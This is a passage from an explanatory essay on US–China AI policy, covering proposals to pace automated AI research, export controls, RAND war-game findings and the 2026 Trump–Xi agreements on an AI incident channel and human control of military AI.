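According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July to prepare for controlling the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* makes a more specific proposal. The government would define when automated research becomes severely risky, and companies that passed that point would have incentives to move resources from their riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

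Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. The American lead averaged about seven months from 2023 to 2025, so American companies could delay by only that long in total before China caught up, if Chinese developers kept their pace. A year's delay would require a longer lead or China's cooperation. The Americans might have somewhat more time, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to learn from if American progress slowed.

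Amodei's proposal combines slowing AI development with export controls on China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in his September essay he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to stop smuggling and remote access. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he said that fearing a race and supporting export controls "aren't really opposed". Anthropic similarly argues that tighter controls could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028 and avoid a destabilising race between near-equals.

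Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reported that China's government reacted angrily. Chinese critics accused Amodei of protecting Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models. In the state newspaper Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes an expert who called the essay "hostile" and "groundless". According to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), critics also feared that the essay would turn AI safety into a geopolitical dispute when the major AI powers needed to cooperate.

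Anthropic has a commercial interest in controls, but that doesn't make its argument wrong. The effect on cooperation is a more serious concern. An agreement to slow down while China is behind could keep it behind permanently, and controls give Beijing reason to suspect that this is the aim. In the race model of Roussel and colleagues, a larger gap also makes the weaker side less willing to pause. Controls can therefore give American companies time to slow down while making a joint slowdown harder to negotiate.

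The two aims would conflict less if the United States offered to relax some export controls in return for verification. For instance, it could sell China better chips that contain guarantee processors. China would then gain something from an agreement besides safety, though it would have to accept foreign monitoring of its data centres.

### The case for going faster

Pacing would prolong what Kreps considers the most dangerous period, when states are uncertain about rivals' AI. In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, she favours a faster and more open race, which she thinks could give states consistent expectations and a shared understanding of the risks.

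If each year of uncertainty carried a 5 percent chance of war, shortening the period from six years to three would lower the total risk from about 26 to 14 percent. But if rushing added more than about a 14 percent chance of an equally bad accident, it would be more dangerous overall. Nobody knows either probability, though the incidents that worried Amodei make the risk of accidents harder to dismiss.

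During a slowdown in AI development, evaluators inside AI companies could provide some of the openness Kreps wants, as long as foreign governments believed their reports. A fast race would probably be less open, because companies and states that expect a lasting advantage have more to hide.

### What officials did in RAND's exercises

Participants in RAND's Two Moonshots exercises also disagreed about who would benefit from being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The six role-plays concerned a Chinese AGI programme that was to cost $200 billion and succeed within 12 months. Later in each run, a leading American company announced that it had already built AGI and asked for government support.

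Participants who thought the first country to make a breakthrough would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hold China back. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. Participants also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether a breakthrough would bring a lasting advantage, because otherwise officials would have to rely on a company that was asking them for money.

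In another RAND exercise, the Robot Insurgency scenario, participants concluded that a successful response depended on preparation before the crisis. They prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan. This supports the thinking behind Rideout, although it is much easier to agree in an exercise that preparation matters than to fund it. The Two Moonshots participants played only the American side, so the exercise can't show whether China would have accepted an understanding.

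### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

In September, after a three-day summit in Washington, the US and China announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Before the announcement, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer had said there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Trump said he would leave AI regulation unchanged, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

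A direct channel between Washington and Beijing is a modest measure, but it could help prevent a conflict started by mistake. If a Chinese AI training run failed during a crisis, Beijing could ask whether American hackers were responsible before it retaliated. The channel works only if the other side answers, though, and in February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

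The results of the November summit in Shenzhen are less certain because they rest largely on what officials said afterwards. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. The report that they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI rests on remarks that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later made to the broadcaster CNBC. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

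Bessent's wording leaves unclear whether the understanding between Trump and Xi covers all military decisions or only major actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI shouldn't act on its own in "major military actions". A drone that chooses its own target after losing its radio signal might break the first rule but not the second. The understanding covers more than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi on nuclear launches, but it is much vaguer.

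These talks went ahead even though Washington tightened its export controls on remote access three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which is some evidence that controls don't rule out all cooperation. But neither government has yet accepted a limit that would require it to give up much, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests that they remain far apart on anything more ambitious.

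IFP recommends using the AI dialogue to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid progress and to prepare ways of verifying them. Technical experts could start before either government agreed to slow down. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could also clarify the military understanding.
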